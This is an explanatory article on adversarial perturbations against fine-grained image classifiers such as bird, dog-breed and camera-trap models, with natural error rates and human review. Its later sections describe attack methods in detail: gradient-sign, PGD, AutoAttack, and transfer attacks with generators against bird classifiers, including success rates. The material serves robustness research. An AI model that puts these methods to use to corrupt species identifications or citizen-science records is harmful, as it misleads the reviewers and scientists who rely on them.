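# Can people see adversarial perturbations on images given to fine-grained classifiers?

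## What is an adversarial perturbation, and what makes a task fine-grained?

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed so that a classifier gives the image a wrong label. A classifier is a program that takes in a photograph and returns the name of a category. The task is called fine-grained when the categories look much alike, as bird species, dog breeds and car models do. Much of the research on adversarial perturbations has used photographs of things that anyone can name, so a person who doubts the classifier's label can check it by looking at the picture. Few people can identify a sparrow's species by looking, so it is less clear how useful a human check is for fine-grained tasks.

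### From pixel values to a label and a confidence

A classifier receives a colour photograph as a list of numbers, three per pixel, for red, green and blue. In ordinary image files, each is a whole number from 0 to 255. Classifiers usually need a fixed image size, commonly 224 by 224 pixels, which gives 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values per photograph. Programmers often divide every value by 255 before the network receives it, so that the range runs from 0 to 1. A change of 1 on the original scale then becomes 1/255, which is why researchers write perturbation sizes as fractions with a denominator of 255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025) used this image size and scaling for the bird photographs in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*.

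The classifier is nowadays a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps with millions of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers to bring the network's answers on labelled photographs as close as possible to the correct labels. The network outputs a score z for each category, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The probability of category i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all categories j. The category with the highest probability becomes the label, and that probability is the classifier's confidence.

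Suppose an invented classifier that covers only three birds gives a photograph scores of 5 for song sparrow, 4 for Lincoln's sparrow and 1 for house wren. These scores convert to probabilities of about 72%, 27% and 1%, so the label is song sparrow with 72% confidence. If a slight change to the pixel values lowers the song sparrow score to 4.4 and raises the Lincoln's sparrow score to 4.6, the label changes to Lincoln's sparrow with 54% confidence. The bird need not look any different, because the label depends only on which score is highest.

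A network computes its own confidence in each label, so we can't assume without checking that 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. People still use confidence, commonly by accepting a label when its confidence passes some threshold and rejecting it otherwise. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) found that the threshold that gave the best decisions with one widely used network was 55% on ImageNet, a general collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, and 50% on dog breeds. They also easily found unaltered dog photographs to which the network gave the wrong breed with a confidence of 80% or more.

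### What separates naming a bird from naming its species

*Fine-Grained Image Analysis with Deep Learning* (Wei, Song and colleagues, 2021) places fine-grained classification between sorting images into basic categories, such as bird, fruit or dog, and recognising individuals, as face identification does. Formally, the set of all labels, Y, is divided into groups, one for each basic category. A general classifier chooses from all of Y, while a fine-grained classifier chooses within a single group, such as birds.

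Categories in the middle of the scale are hard to tell apart because the differences between them can be smaller than the differences within them. Birds differ from fruit far more than they differ from one another. But two bird species may differ by a stripe or the colour of a bill, while two photographs of one species may differ in pose, lighting, age, sex and background. Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011), in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*, note that some pairs of species, such as some sparrows, are nearly indistinguishable even for expert bird watchers. Dog breeds are hard to tell apart for the same reason, and no single feature separates them all. According to Khosla, Jayadevaprakash and colleagues, in *Novel Dataset for Fine-Grained Image Categorization*, the basset hound and the bloodhound have very similar faces but differ in colour, while the Japanese spaniel and the papillon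 share their colouring but differ in the face. Dogs of one breed also vary in coat colour, puppies differ from adults, and owners clip their dogs and put clothes on them.

The feature that decides the label may also take up very little of the picture. *The iNaturalist Species Classification and Detection Dataset* (Van Horn, Mac Aodha and colleagues, 2017) shows a two-spotted and a seven-spotted ladybird side by side, distinguished by their spots. The paper also notes two facts that limit human checks. Only a few specialists can label the images in a typical fine-grained domain, and some species can't be identified from a photograph because telling them apart takes genetics or dissection. Car models are easier to identify from photographs, since two cars of one model have the same shape and differ mainly in angle, light and paint.

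### The three image collections

CUB-200-2011 is the standard test for bird classifiers. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species, with about 60 for most species. Wah and colleagues collected the photographs from Flickr and filtered them with the help of paid online workers. Caltech, which hosts the dataset, warns that some of the photographs also appear in ImageNet. Many bird classifiers start from a network trained on ImageNet, so their training may have included some of the test photographs.

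Stanford Dogs has 20,580 photographs of 120 dog breeds, all from ImageNet. Khosla and colleagues compared each photograph with Wikipedia images of the breed and removed photographs that were blurred, heavily obscured or duplicated. The 120 breeds are among ImageNet's 1,000 categories, so an ordinary ImageNet classifier can name them without further training, and Nguyen and colleagues used one this way.

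iNaturalist is both a website where people post sightings of wild plants and animals and the source of several research collections. The first large one, from 2017, has 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species. Van Horn and colleagues kept only species that at least 20 different people had recorded, with names that the site's volunteers had agreed on. They made no attempt to even out the numbers, and the commonest species in the training set has about 435 times as many pictures as the rarest. Of the three collections it comes closest to what a working identification app has to deal with.

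The "correct" label in each case is a human judgment. Van Horn and colleagues cite an estimate that up to 4% of the pictures in some fine-grained ImageNet categories are mislabeled.

### How large is a small change?

The original image x is a list of 150,528 values between 0 and 1, and the perturbation δ is a list of the same length. The classifier receives x + δ. The attack succeeds if the classifier labels x + δ incorrectly, and the perturbation counts as small if its size does not exceed a chosen limit, the perturbation budget ε (epsilon). Two measures of size are most common.

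The L∞ norm of δ is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every value by up to 8 on the 0 to 255 scale, about 3% of the range, so a value of 120 may end anywhere from 112 to 128. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, √(Σ δᵢ²). It measures the total amount of change, regardless of how the attacker distributes it.

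If all 150,528 values change by 8/255, the L2 norm is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 0.0314 × 388 ≈ 12.2. Conversely, an L2 norm of 8 spread evenly changes each value by 8/388 ≈ 0.0206, or about 5/255. An attacker can also concentrate the change in fewer values. With an L2 norm of 8, 64 values can change by the full range, from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn 21 black pixels white. The table gives the same calculation for the most common budgets.

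| L∞ budget | Share of the range | L2 size if every value of a 224 × 224 colour image changes by the full budget |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.4% | 1.5 |
| 2/255 | 0.8% | 3.0 |
| 4/255 | 1.6% | 6.1 |
| 8/255 | 3.1% | 12.2 |
| 16/255 | 6.3% | 24.3 |
| 32/255 | 12.5% | 48.7 |

The last column depends on the size of the image. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels, a common format in general research on adversarial perturbations, has only 3,072 values, so changing every value by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.7. An L2 budget is therefore hard to interpret without the image size. Neither norm is a good guide to what a person would notice, because both weight a value in the bird's eye the same as one in the blurred sky behind it, and a fine speckle can have the same norm as a faint tint over the whole picture.

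Perturbations also have a minimum size, because an 8-bit image file cannot store a change of less than one step. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that a widely reproduced perturbation, which makes a classifier label a panda a "gibbon", is too small for a standard image file to store.

Elsayed and colleagues correct two common misunderstandings of the definition. An adversarial image is designed to cause a mistake, but its perturbation need not be invisible, and the model's answer need not differ from human judgment. Otherwise, an adversarial image that also fooled people would be a contradiction in terms. To decide what counts as a mistake, they take the label that people gave the clean image and assume that a small perturbation doesn't change the true category. This assumption is hardly controversial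 for cats and dogs, but it deserves more scrutiny for species, because their distinguishing marks can be faint. A perturbation budget of 8/255 is too small to hide a black spot on a red ladybird, but it might be enough to add a slight wash of yellow to a pale flank.

Adversarial perturbations target a classifier's scores and normally leave the bird's visible features as they were. They therefore differ from the AI edits to wildlife photographs that have recently raised concerns about species records, which can change those features. The policy on edited media at eBird, a database of bird sightings, gives two examples. An AI "enhancement" tool added a dark stripe to the face of a grasshopper sparrow, a species that lacks it, and a request to make a photograph of an epaulet oriole look better produced something very close to a red-winged blackbird. A careful birder who trusts such an image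 will reason correctly from what it shows and still identify the wrong species. Known cases are rare so far. ETV Bharat's *AI-Enhanced Bird Photos Pose Credibility Threat In Citizen Science Platforms* (2026) reports about 1,400 flagged images among more than 610 million on iNaturalist, with an unknown number undetected.

### Who checks the label, and three questions about what they see

App users are the largest group of people who review species identifications. About six million people use iNaturalist every month, its director told CBS News for *How iNaturalist app users have fun while aiding science*. KPBS's *City Nature Challenge gets more people observing nature* (2026) describes how a user uploads a photograph, the app immediately suggests a name, and other people then give their opinions. The user is therefore the first person to review the suggested name and is often the least informed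 reviewer.

A second group is volunteers who confirm other people's records. Under iNaturalist's *What is the Data Quality Assessment*, a record normally becomes "Research Grade" when more than two thirds of the people who identified it agree on the species, so three out of four is enough but two out of three is not. These records go to scientists and also supplied the species names in the 2017 collection, so a wrong label that volunteers miss can end up in the training data of a later classifier. Curators and reviewers play a similar role at eBird, whose photographs also train an identification app. A third group is ecologists who set up camera traps, which take pictures when an animal passes. They let a classifier sort the thousands of pictures, then check some or all of its labels.

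What would it mean for a perturbation to get past any of these people? Discussions of the subject tend to run three questions together:

- Does the person notice that someone has altered the image?
- Does the person see a different category in it?
- Does the person accept the classifier's wrong label?

Researchers have shown people adversarially perturbed images in quite different experiments. Redgrave and Czajka measured how often people noticed that an image was perturbed. Elsayed and colleagues flashed pictures for about a fifteenth of a second and had people choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. They avoided fine-grained categories because typical people may not know what a Chesapeake Bay retriever is. Nguyen and colleagues showed people a photograph with the classifier's label and confidence and asked whether the label was right. Some of the photographs were perturbed pictures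 of dogs.

Whether people notice a perturbation, whether they accept the wrong label, and whether the perturbation affects their vision are separate questions. Someone may notice a strange grain in a photograph, attribute it to a cheap phone, and still accept the label. A good birder may notice nothing odd and still reject the label because the bird is plainly a tern and not a gull. Someone who has never heard of a Japanese spaniel may accept that name for a papillon whether or not the image is perturbed, so accepting a wrong label doesn't show that the perturbation affected the person's vision. The share of wrong labels that people accept on perturbed images therefore means little unless it is compared with the share they accept on natural errors, which are a classifier's mistakes on unaltered images.

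## How often do classifiers confuse similar categories when nobody has altered the image?

The error rate on unaltered images depends on the classifier and the task. The best bird and dog classifiers now mislabel fewer than one in ten images in the standard datasets, while general-purpose models that must give the scientific name of any organism are wrong most of the time.

### Classifiers built for one kind of object, and BioCLIP 2

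The usual measure is top-1 accuracy, the share of photographs for which the classifier's highest-scoring category is correct. *Benchmarking Large Vision-Language Models on Fine-Grained Image Tasks* (Yu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) lists the best published results for classifiers that specialise in one kind of object: 93.1% on the birds of CUB-200-2011, 97.3% on Stanford Dogs and 97.1% on a collection of 196 car models. These classifiers still mislabel about one bird in 14 and one dog in 37.

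Such classifiers choose from a short, fixed list, but BioCLIP 2 (Gu, Stevens and colleagues, 2025) has a far longer one. It was trained on 214 million pictures of about 952,000 taxa (named groups of organisms). Training moves its image network's output for a photograph closer to its text network's output for the correct taxonomic name, and further from the outputs for other names. To identify a new photograph, BioCLIP 2 compares it with every candidate name and picks the closest. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because the user supplies no labelled examples. In five-shot classification, the user supplies five per species.

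On NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, BioCLIP 2 was 74.9% accurate zero-shot and 92.4% accurate five-shot. Its zero-shot accuracy averaged 55.6% over ten collections, but it was 3.9% on plankton and 96.8% on one set of plants. Part of this variation comes from how many names the model has to choose from. A random guess would be right 4% of the time on the plants, which implies about 25 names, and 0.2% of the time on NABirds, which implies about 500.

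Overlap between training and test pictures can also inflate a score. Gu and colleagues removed copies and near copies of their test images from their training data. *ShellfishNet* (2026), a test on marine molluscs, reports a score of 88.0% for BioCLIP 2 when given no examples of the task, while the best of 23 models trained for the task averaged 84.4%. But most of the test photographs come from iNaturalist, which also supplied BioCLIP 2's training data. Without a complete list of the training images, nobody can tell whether they include some of the test photographs.

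### General models and the drop from genus to species

Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, tested 18 general multimodal models, which take in pictures and text and answer in words. The test used 100,000 photographs of 3,403 species, from arachnids to mosses. For each photograph, the models had to name the organism's species, genus, family, order, class and phylum without any options to choose from. The table compares their average accuracy with that of BioCLIP 2, which chose from its full list of names.

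| Rank | BioCLIP 2 | Average of 18 general models |
|---|---|---|
| Phylum | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Class | 87.4% | 54.5% |
| Order | 82.1% | 54.1% |
| Family | 77.5% | 38.2% |
| Genus | 69.1% | 24.7% |
| Species (scientific name) | 54.4% | 12.3% |

The scores in the top row are less impressive than they look because half the photographs show chordates, the phylum that contains all vertebrates. A program that always answered "Chordata" would score 50%, and three of the 18 models did worse than that. At species level, always giving the same answer would score at most 0.5%, the share of photographs that show the most common species. The best general model reached 26.9%. Larger models improved mainly at the coarse ranks. Going from 8 billion to 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), one family of models gained 18.7 percentage points at class level but only 6.5 at species level.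 The scores in BioCLIP 2's column are inflated because the photographs come from the corpus on which it trained.

Accuracy depends as much on the form of the question as on the model. When Rayeed and colleagues asked general models for an organism's common name, the models averaged 3.9%. When the researchers gave them four names to choose from, they averaged 64.5% on the same photographs. The researchers drew the wrong options at random from the same taxonomic class, so the alternatives for a sparrow might include a heron and a parrot.

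Yu and colleagues asked InternVL3, a general model, multiple-choice questions about the birds in CUB-200-2011. It scored 99.8% when it had to pick the class, 90.8% when it had to pick the genus, and 61.2% when it had to choose between species of the same genus, such as two kinds of albatross. On yes-or-no questions about species it scored 62.5%, where random guessing would score about 50%. Yu and colleagues also tested two commercial models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which lost accuracy in the same way as the categories became finer. Rayeed and colleagues tested only models with downloadable weights and did not let them reason step by step, so their low figures may understate what the strongest models can do.

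According to *Can Edge-Deployable Vision-Language Models Identify Species?* (2026), general models small enough to run on a local device sometimes confidently name a species that does not exist, a mistake that a classifier with a fixed list of species cannot make. A reviewer can catch this mistake by looking up the name, but that check won't catch a model that gives the real name of a similar species.

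### What a single average conceals

Suppose a survey has 900 photographs of one common species and five photographs each of 20 rare ones. A classifier that correctly identifies 95% of the photographs of the common species and 20% of those of each rare species has a top-1 accuracy of 87.5%. Averaging the accuracies for the 21 species gives about 24%. Top-1 accuracy is the better guide to how the classifier will do on the next photograph, but the per-species average is more useful for judging whether to trust it on a species picked from the list.

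Real collections show the same pattern. *StreetTree* (2026) tested a version of BioCLIP, the predecessor of BioCLIP 2, on street trees after extra training on trees. It averaged 16.1% on frequent species, 11.3% on common ones and 6.2% on rare ones. Yu and colleagues asked LLaVA, an older general model, yes-or-no questions about bird species. Its accuracy was nearly 90% for some species and about 30% for others. After further training on equal numbers of pictures per species, it did well on all of them, so the weak species had been poorly covered in its earlier training rather than being inherently harder to recognise.

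A classifier can also score low because its categories don't match the test's. *Reevaluating Automated Wildlife Species Detection* (Haider, 2025) repeated an earlier study of European mammals, using a classifier trained only on ImageNet. The new test used ten pictures of each of 90 kinds of animal. Top-1 accuracy was 62% overall, but at least 90% on 48 categories and zero on 26. Those 26 are weak evidence that the classifier confuses similar animals. Haider notes that ImageNet has no category for some of the animals, such as bats, so the classifier could not have identified them correctly. Many of the 90 "species" are also broad groups such as "bear" or "butterfly".

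Haider also reports a macro F1 score of 0.28. The F1 score for a category is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the classifier's uses of that category's name that are right, and recall R is the share of the category's photographs that get the right name. Macro F1 is the average over categories. The score of 0.28 is hard to reconcile with the accuracies that Haider lists, which imply an average of at least about 0.5 over the 90 categories, whichever categories the wrong answers landed on. The calculation probably also counted ImageNet names outside the 90, such as "honeycomb", which the classifier gave for a beetle, as extra categories with a score of zero. The 26 failures are real, but 0.28 exaggerates how badly the classifier did on the rest.

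### Camera traps at new sites

Camera-trap classifiers often do worse in places they weren't trained on, partly because they can learn to rely on the backgrounds in their training pictures. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, therefore tested four models on 31,131 images from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi, none of which contributed training data to the main model. That model, DeepFaune-SSA, finds the animal in the picture, then chooses among 33 kinds of sub-Saharan animal. It named the exact species in 90.1% of the images, with accuracy ranging only from 89.4% to 91.3% across savanna, woodland and desert. Its macro F1 was 0.90, so it did not reach that overall accuracy while entirely missing a group of species. It could not be scored on seven of its 33 categories, including gorilla and chimpanzee, which do not appear in the test images.

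Google's SpeciesNet, which covers more than 2,000 labels worldwide, scored 53.0% on the same images, partly because it often gives a label broader than a species. *Hierarchical Re-Classification* (2025), by Markoff and Galaktionovs, who run a company that makes camera-trap software, describes how SpeciesNet chooses its label. It rules out species that don't live in the region, and if its confidence in every remaining species is too low, it moves up to the genus, the family or a still broader group, and finally to "animal". In Fergus's test it gave a species in 57% of the images and was right in 93.6% of those. In another 31.7% it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Fergus counted these as errors because a ranger who had asked for alerts about buffalo would not get one.

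SpeciesNet would give a reviewer a wrong species name for just under 4 images in 100 (6.4% of 57%). DeepFaune-SSA would do so for about 8, because it was wrong on about 10 in 100 and had found no animal in fewer than 2 of those. SpeciesNet therefore gives fewer false species names despite its much lower accuracy, but it leaves far more images for the reviewer to identify. Markoff and Galaktionovs found that SpeciesNet also often gave no species name on some of the Namibian images, where it labelled 4,041 of 15,031 detected animals "animal", "mammal" or blank.

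### Most mistakes stay close to home

Nguyen and colleagues ran ResNet-34, a widely used ImageNet classifier, on 5,881 unaltered dog photographs. It could choose any ImageNet category, but it labelled only 71 of the photographs as something other than a dog. Its accuracy on the other 5,810 was 77.4%, so it mistook one breed for another in about 1,300 of them. These confusions between breeds made up about 95% of its mistakes. A newer classifier would make fewer mistakes, but the proportion shows that when categories are this similar, most errors are confusions between them.

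Classifiers also confuse similar animals in camera-trap pictures. Fergus reports that DeepFaune-SSA's most frequent mistakes were between animals of similar build, often in infrared pictures taken at night. It labelled 93 impala as common duiker, 90 spotted hyenas as jackals, 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins and 68 eland as bongo, and it mixed up vervet monkeys and baboons 144 times. Together these made up about one in six of its errors, and the rest were spread across pairs it confused less often. Giant pangolins and bongos do not occur in the three test collections, so a reviewer with a list of the local animals could have rejected those labels without studying the picture.

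Classifiers also confuse dissimilar categories. In the test by Rayeed and colleagues, which covered a much wider range of organisms, BioCLIP 2 got even the taxonomic class wrong for about 13% of the photographs.

### Weighing an error by taxonomic distance

Plain accuracy counts a song sparrow labelled as a Lincoln's sparrow and a song sparrow labelled as a mushroom as equally wrong. Rayeed and colleagues also report a graded score, Wu–Palmer similarity, which measures how far down the tree of life the two names stay together:

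similarity = 2 × depth(shared group) / (depth(answer) + depth(truth))

The shared group is the smallest one that contains both. If we count kingdom as depth 1 and species as depth 7, a photograph of a song sparrow gives these scores:

| Classifier's answer | Smallest shared group | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Song sparrow | Species | 1.00 |
| The genus *Melospiza*, with no species | Genus | 0.92 |
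| Lincoln's sparrow | Genus | 0.86 |
| White-throated sparrow | Family | 0.71 |
| House wren | Order | 0.57 |
| Mallard | Class | 0.43 |
| Two-spotted ladybird | Kingdom | 0.14 |

The score suits an ecologist who can still use the right genus. It is less useful for judging which mistakes a person would make or forgive, because animals that look alike may not be closely related. Aardvarks and giant pangolins look alike but belong to different orders, so mistaking one for the other scores 0.43, the same as calling a song sparrow a mallard. The score can't distinguish between mistakes among dog breeds, since all breeds belong to one species. Vague labels can also score highly. Labelling a buffalo "Bovidae family" scores 0.83, although that label is useless for an alert about buffalo.

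### Errors in the answer key, and how people score

Accuracy measures agreement with the dataset's labels, some of which are wrong. By one estimate, up to 4% of the pictures in some fine-grained ImageNet categories are mislabeled. If that is right, label errors there are about as common as the best dog classifier's disagreements with the Stanford Dogs labels, which occur on 2.7% of photographs. Some of these apparent mistakes may be correct answers to mislabeled pictures. Nguyen and colleagues re-examined general ImageNet photographs of medium difficulty that one group of their reviewers had misjudged, and found that about 63% had debatable labels.

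Even when an image is labelled with the right species, a classifier's correct answer can be counted as an error because the species has more than one name. A cougar may appear as *Felis concolor* or *Puma concolor*, and Rayeed and colleagues found Swedish, Danish and Norwegian words among the common names in their source data. They had to accept synonyms and translate names to score answers correctly. For BioCLIP 2, Gu and colleagues reduced about 1.36 million taxonomic entries to 952,000 by removing synonyms, provisional names and similar entries. Missing labels can also distort a score. When Fergus ran DeepFaune-SSA on test images from the projects that supplied its training data, 854 of its 904 apparent false detections were in places where nobody had marked an animal, and many of these were real animals that the annotators had left out.

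Rayeed and colleagues don't report how well experts or lay people do on the same photographs, and the comparison by Yu and colleagues gives no human accuracy for CUB-200-2011 or Stanford Dogs. Fergus writes that models now approach the accuracy of trained annotators in many camera-trap settings. The closest figure for lay people comes from Nguyen and colleagues, whose participants caught about 42% of the wrong labels on unaltered dog photographs, while random guessing would have caught half. Participants had a name to check and sample pictures of the breed, so this doesn't measure how often they could have named the dog unaided. But it suggests that a lay reviewer is unlikely to correct many of the breed confusions that classifiers produce.

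Ordinary confusion between similar categories makes attacks harder to detect from the labels. If a perturbation changes the label from sparrow to toaster, the label is suspicious however the picture looks. A change from song sparrow to Lincoln's sparrow is the kind of mistake the classifier makes anyway. Suppose a bird classifier with 93.1% accuracy labels 10,000 photographs, and an attacker has successfully perturbed ten more. About 700 labels are then wrong, ten of them because of the attack. Even an expert who corrects all 700 has no reason, from the labels alone, to suspect those ten.

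## How are the perturbations made and tested?

An attacker who has a copy of a bird classifier can calculate how changing each pixel value would affect the label, then shift every value slightly in the direction that favors a wrong label. Without a copy, the attacker can compute the perturbation on another classifier and hope it also works on the bird classifier. The perturbation must still work after any processing the file undergoes before reaching the classifier, and saving a photograph as a JPEG undoes many weak perturbations.

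### The gradient-sign method

Most attacks start from the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does on one photograph. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. In the invented example with three birds, song sparrow had a probability of 72%, so the loss was 0.33. When the altered scores cut that probability to 44%, the loss rose to 0.81. Training changes the network's parameters to reduce the loss, while an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixel values to increase the loss.

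The attacker first computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, written ∇ₓL. This is a list of 150,528 numbers, one per pixel value. Each gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value increased slightly and the others stayed put. A single backward pass through the network produces the whole list. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned it into an attack that takes only one step, the gradient-sign method:

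x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The attacker raises each pixel value by the full budget ε if raising it would increase the loss, and lowers it by ε if raising it would decrease the loss. The attacker then sets any result below 0 to 0 and any result above 1 to 1. The size of each gradient entry doesn't matter, because an L∞ budget limits every value separately, so leaving some values unchanged would not allow larger changes to others.

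### Why many tiny changes add up

The simplest case is a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a species' score. Let dᵢ be the song sparrow's weight for value i minus the Lincoln's sparrow's weight. If the attacker lowers every value whose dᵢ is positive by ε, and raises every value whose dᵢ is negative by ε, the gap between the two scores shrinks by ε × Σ|dᵢ|. The label changes when the gap closes, so the budget needed is:

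ε = score gap / Σ|dᵢ|

Two invented examples show how the number of values in an image affects the budget an attacker needs. If an image has only four values, with weight differences of 0.5, −0.3, 0.8 and −0.4 and a score gap of 1, the absolute differences add up to 2. The attacker then needs a budget of 0.5, which is half the full range and easy to see. If a photograph has 150,528 values and the same gap, and its weight differences average only 0.001 in absolute size, they add up to about 150.5. The budget falls to 0.0066, or 1.7/255, so changing each value by two steps on the 0 to 255 scale is enough to close the gap.

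Random noise of the same size has almost no effect on the gap, because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. If every weight difference in the large example has an absolute size of 0.001, noise with random signs typically moves the gap about 1/388 as much as the attack does (388 is approximately the square root of 150,528).

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. A budget of 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. That budget is far larger than those used for photographs, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

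### PGD

A neural network is only roughly linear over short distances, so the gradient computed at the original photograph becomes less accurate as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

1. Start from the original photograph, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
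3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Cut back any value that is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the allotted number of steps runs out.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one round as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)))

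where y is the correct label and Π stands for the cutting back in step 4. Suppose a value starts at 120 on the 0 to 255 scale, with a budget of 8 and a step of 3. It may go to 123, then 126, then 129, which the attacker cuts back to 128. If the gradient changes sign at the next round, the value drops to 125. Under an L2 budget, the attacker instead follows the gradient itself, and shrinks the whole perturbation in proportion whenever its norm exceeds the limit.

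The settings vary a lot. Redgrave and Czajka perturbed bird photographs for adversarial training using 32 steps of 1/255 with a budget of 8/255. Nguyen and colleagues attacked dog photographs using 40 steps of 1/30 (about 8.5/255) with a budget of 16/255, so two steps in the same direction could reach the limit.

To test whether PGD was likely to miss a much more damaging perturbation, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual images. The loss rose quickly, levelled off, and ended at similar values each time. They concluded that other attacks relying on the gradient would probably not do much better. Their images were handwritten digits and small pictures of everyday objects. Later work found classifiers on which PGD fails.

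### Any wrong label, or a chosen look-alike

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it gives the label the attacker chose, such as Lincoln's sparrow. For a targeted attack, the attacker puts the chosen label into the loss in place of the correct one and steps in the direction that lowers the loss. In the linear example, house wren starts 4 points behind song sparrow, and Lincoln's sparrow starts 1 point behind. With the same average weight difference, reaching house wren would take a budget of 6.8/255, compared with 1.7/255 for Lincoln's sparrow. Look-alikes do not always need so small a budget, because a classifier may also have similar weights for similar species, which makes the sum in the denominator smaller.

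An untargeted attack may well end at a look-alike anyway, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss pushes up each wrong category's score in proportion to that category's current probability. In the invented example, Lincoln's sparrow has about 20 times the probability of house wren, so its score gets about 20 times the weight in the first step. An untargeted attack can therefore produce the kind of mistake that the classifier already makes on unperturbed images.

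### What the attacker knows, and how researchers test

In *Adversarial Attack across Datasets*, Qin, Xiong and colleagues (2021) sort attacks by the attacker's access to the classifier. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the network and can compute gradients. In a query attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker can't query the classifier, so they make the perturbation using a substitute network, usually one trained on the same categories. Qin and colleagues add a harder setting, in which the attacker also doesn't know the categories or the image size.

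Robust accuracy is normally measured assuming the attacker has full access to the classifier, since the aim is to find the worst case. A weak attack makes a fragile classifier look robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, trace failures of PGD to its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. With this loss, when a classifier gives its label a probability very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. On a published classifier for small images, they divided all the scores by a constant, which doesn't change the labels. This restored the gradient and let PGD find many more perturbations.

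Their remedy is AutoAttack, a fixed battery of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that starts with a large step and halves it when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss
- the same procedure with a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, aimed at nine wrong categories in turn
- FAB, a white-box attack of a different design, also aimed at nine categories
- Square Attack, which changes square patches at random and uses only the classifier's answers, so a vanishing gradient can't block it

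An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the attacks on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. For all but two, they measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the difference was more than 10 percentage points. They present the four attacks as a minimum test, since a defence that passes can still fail against an attack designed specifically against it.

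*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) reports that AutoAttack has since become the de facto standard, and cites earlier work on why a single fixed budget is an unreliable way to judge a classifier. A test at 8/255 alone can't distinguish a classifier that fails at 1/255 from one that doesn't fail until 7/255. This matters more when people check the images, since perturbations of 1/255 and 8/255 may not be equally easy to see. Redgrave and Czajka therefore ran AutoAttack on their bird classifiers at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

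### Transfer to bird classifiers from models trained on other data

Few outsiders have a copy of an identification app's classifier, but anyone can download a network trained on ImageNet. In *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether perturbations made with such a network also fool three bird classifiers trained on CUB-200-2011, using a budget of 10/255.

Plain PGD barely transferred, lowering accuracy by only 6 or 7 percentage points. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (2025) summarises the usual explanation, which is that taking many steps against one network fits the perturbation too closely to that network. Randomly resizing the image before each step reduces the problem, and a PGD variant that does this transferred somewhat better.

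Zhang and colleagues did much better with a generator, a second network that perturbs a photograph in a single pass. They trained it on ImageNet photographs to make the middle layers of an ImageNet network respond as differently as possible to the clean and perturbed versions. The last layers of such a network are specific to its 1,000 categories, but the middle layers are thought to detect general features that other networks also use.

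In *NAT*, Nakka and Alahi (2025) noticed that generators of this type tend to produce almost the same pattern for every photograph and disturb only a few of the middle layer's 512 channels. They instead trained 40 generators, each aimed at a single channel, and counted an attack as successful if the classifier mislabeled any of the first one, ten or forty perturbed versions. The table shows accuracy on bird images when the substitute network was the same ImageNet model, VGG-16.

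| Attack at 10/255 | ResNet-50 | SENet154 | SE-ResNet101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 86.8% | 86.6% |
| PGD (Zhang and colleagues) | 80.7% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| PGD variant with random resizing (Zhang and colleagues) | 70.0% | 62.9% | 70.6% |
| One generator (Zhang and colleagues) | 32.7% | 53.0% | 58.0% |
| Channel generators, 1 try (Nakka and Alahi) | 36.5% | 37.6% | 49.7% |
| Channel generators, 10 tries (Nakka and Alahi) | 11.6% | 17.1% | 31.4% |
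| Channel generators, 40 tries (Nakka and Alahi) | 6.0% | 12.1% | 24.8% |

The rows for 10 and 40 tries assume that the attacker can submit several versions and find out which one worked. This is easy with an app that answers immediately, but harder with a survey that sorts pictures privately. The choice of substitute network also matters. In results listed in *Prompt-Driven Contrastive Learning for Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (2024), training the single generator against a different ImageNet network, DenseNet-169, left the three bird classifiers with 21.8%, 29.3% and 39.1% accuracy.

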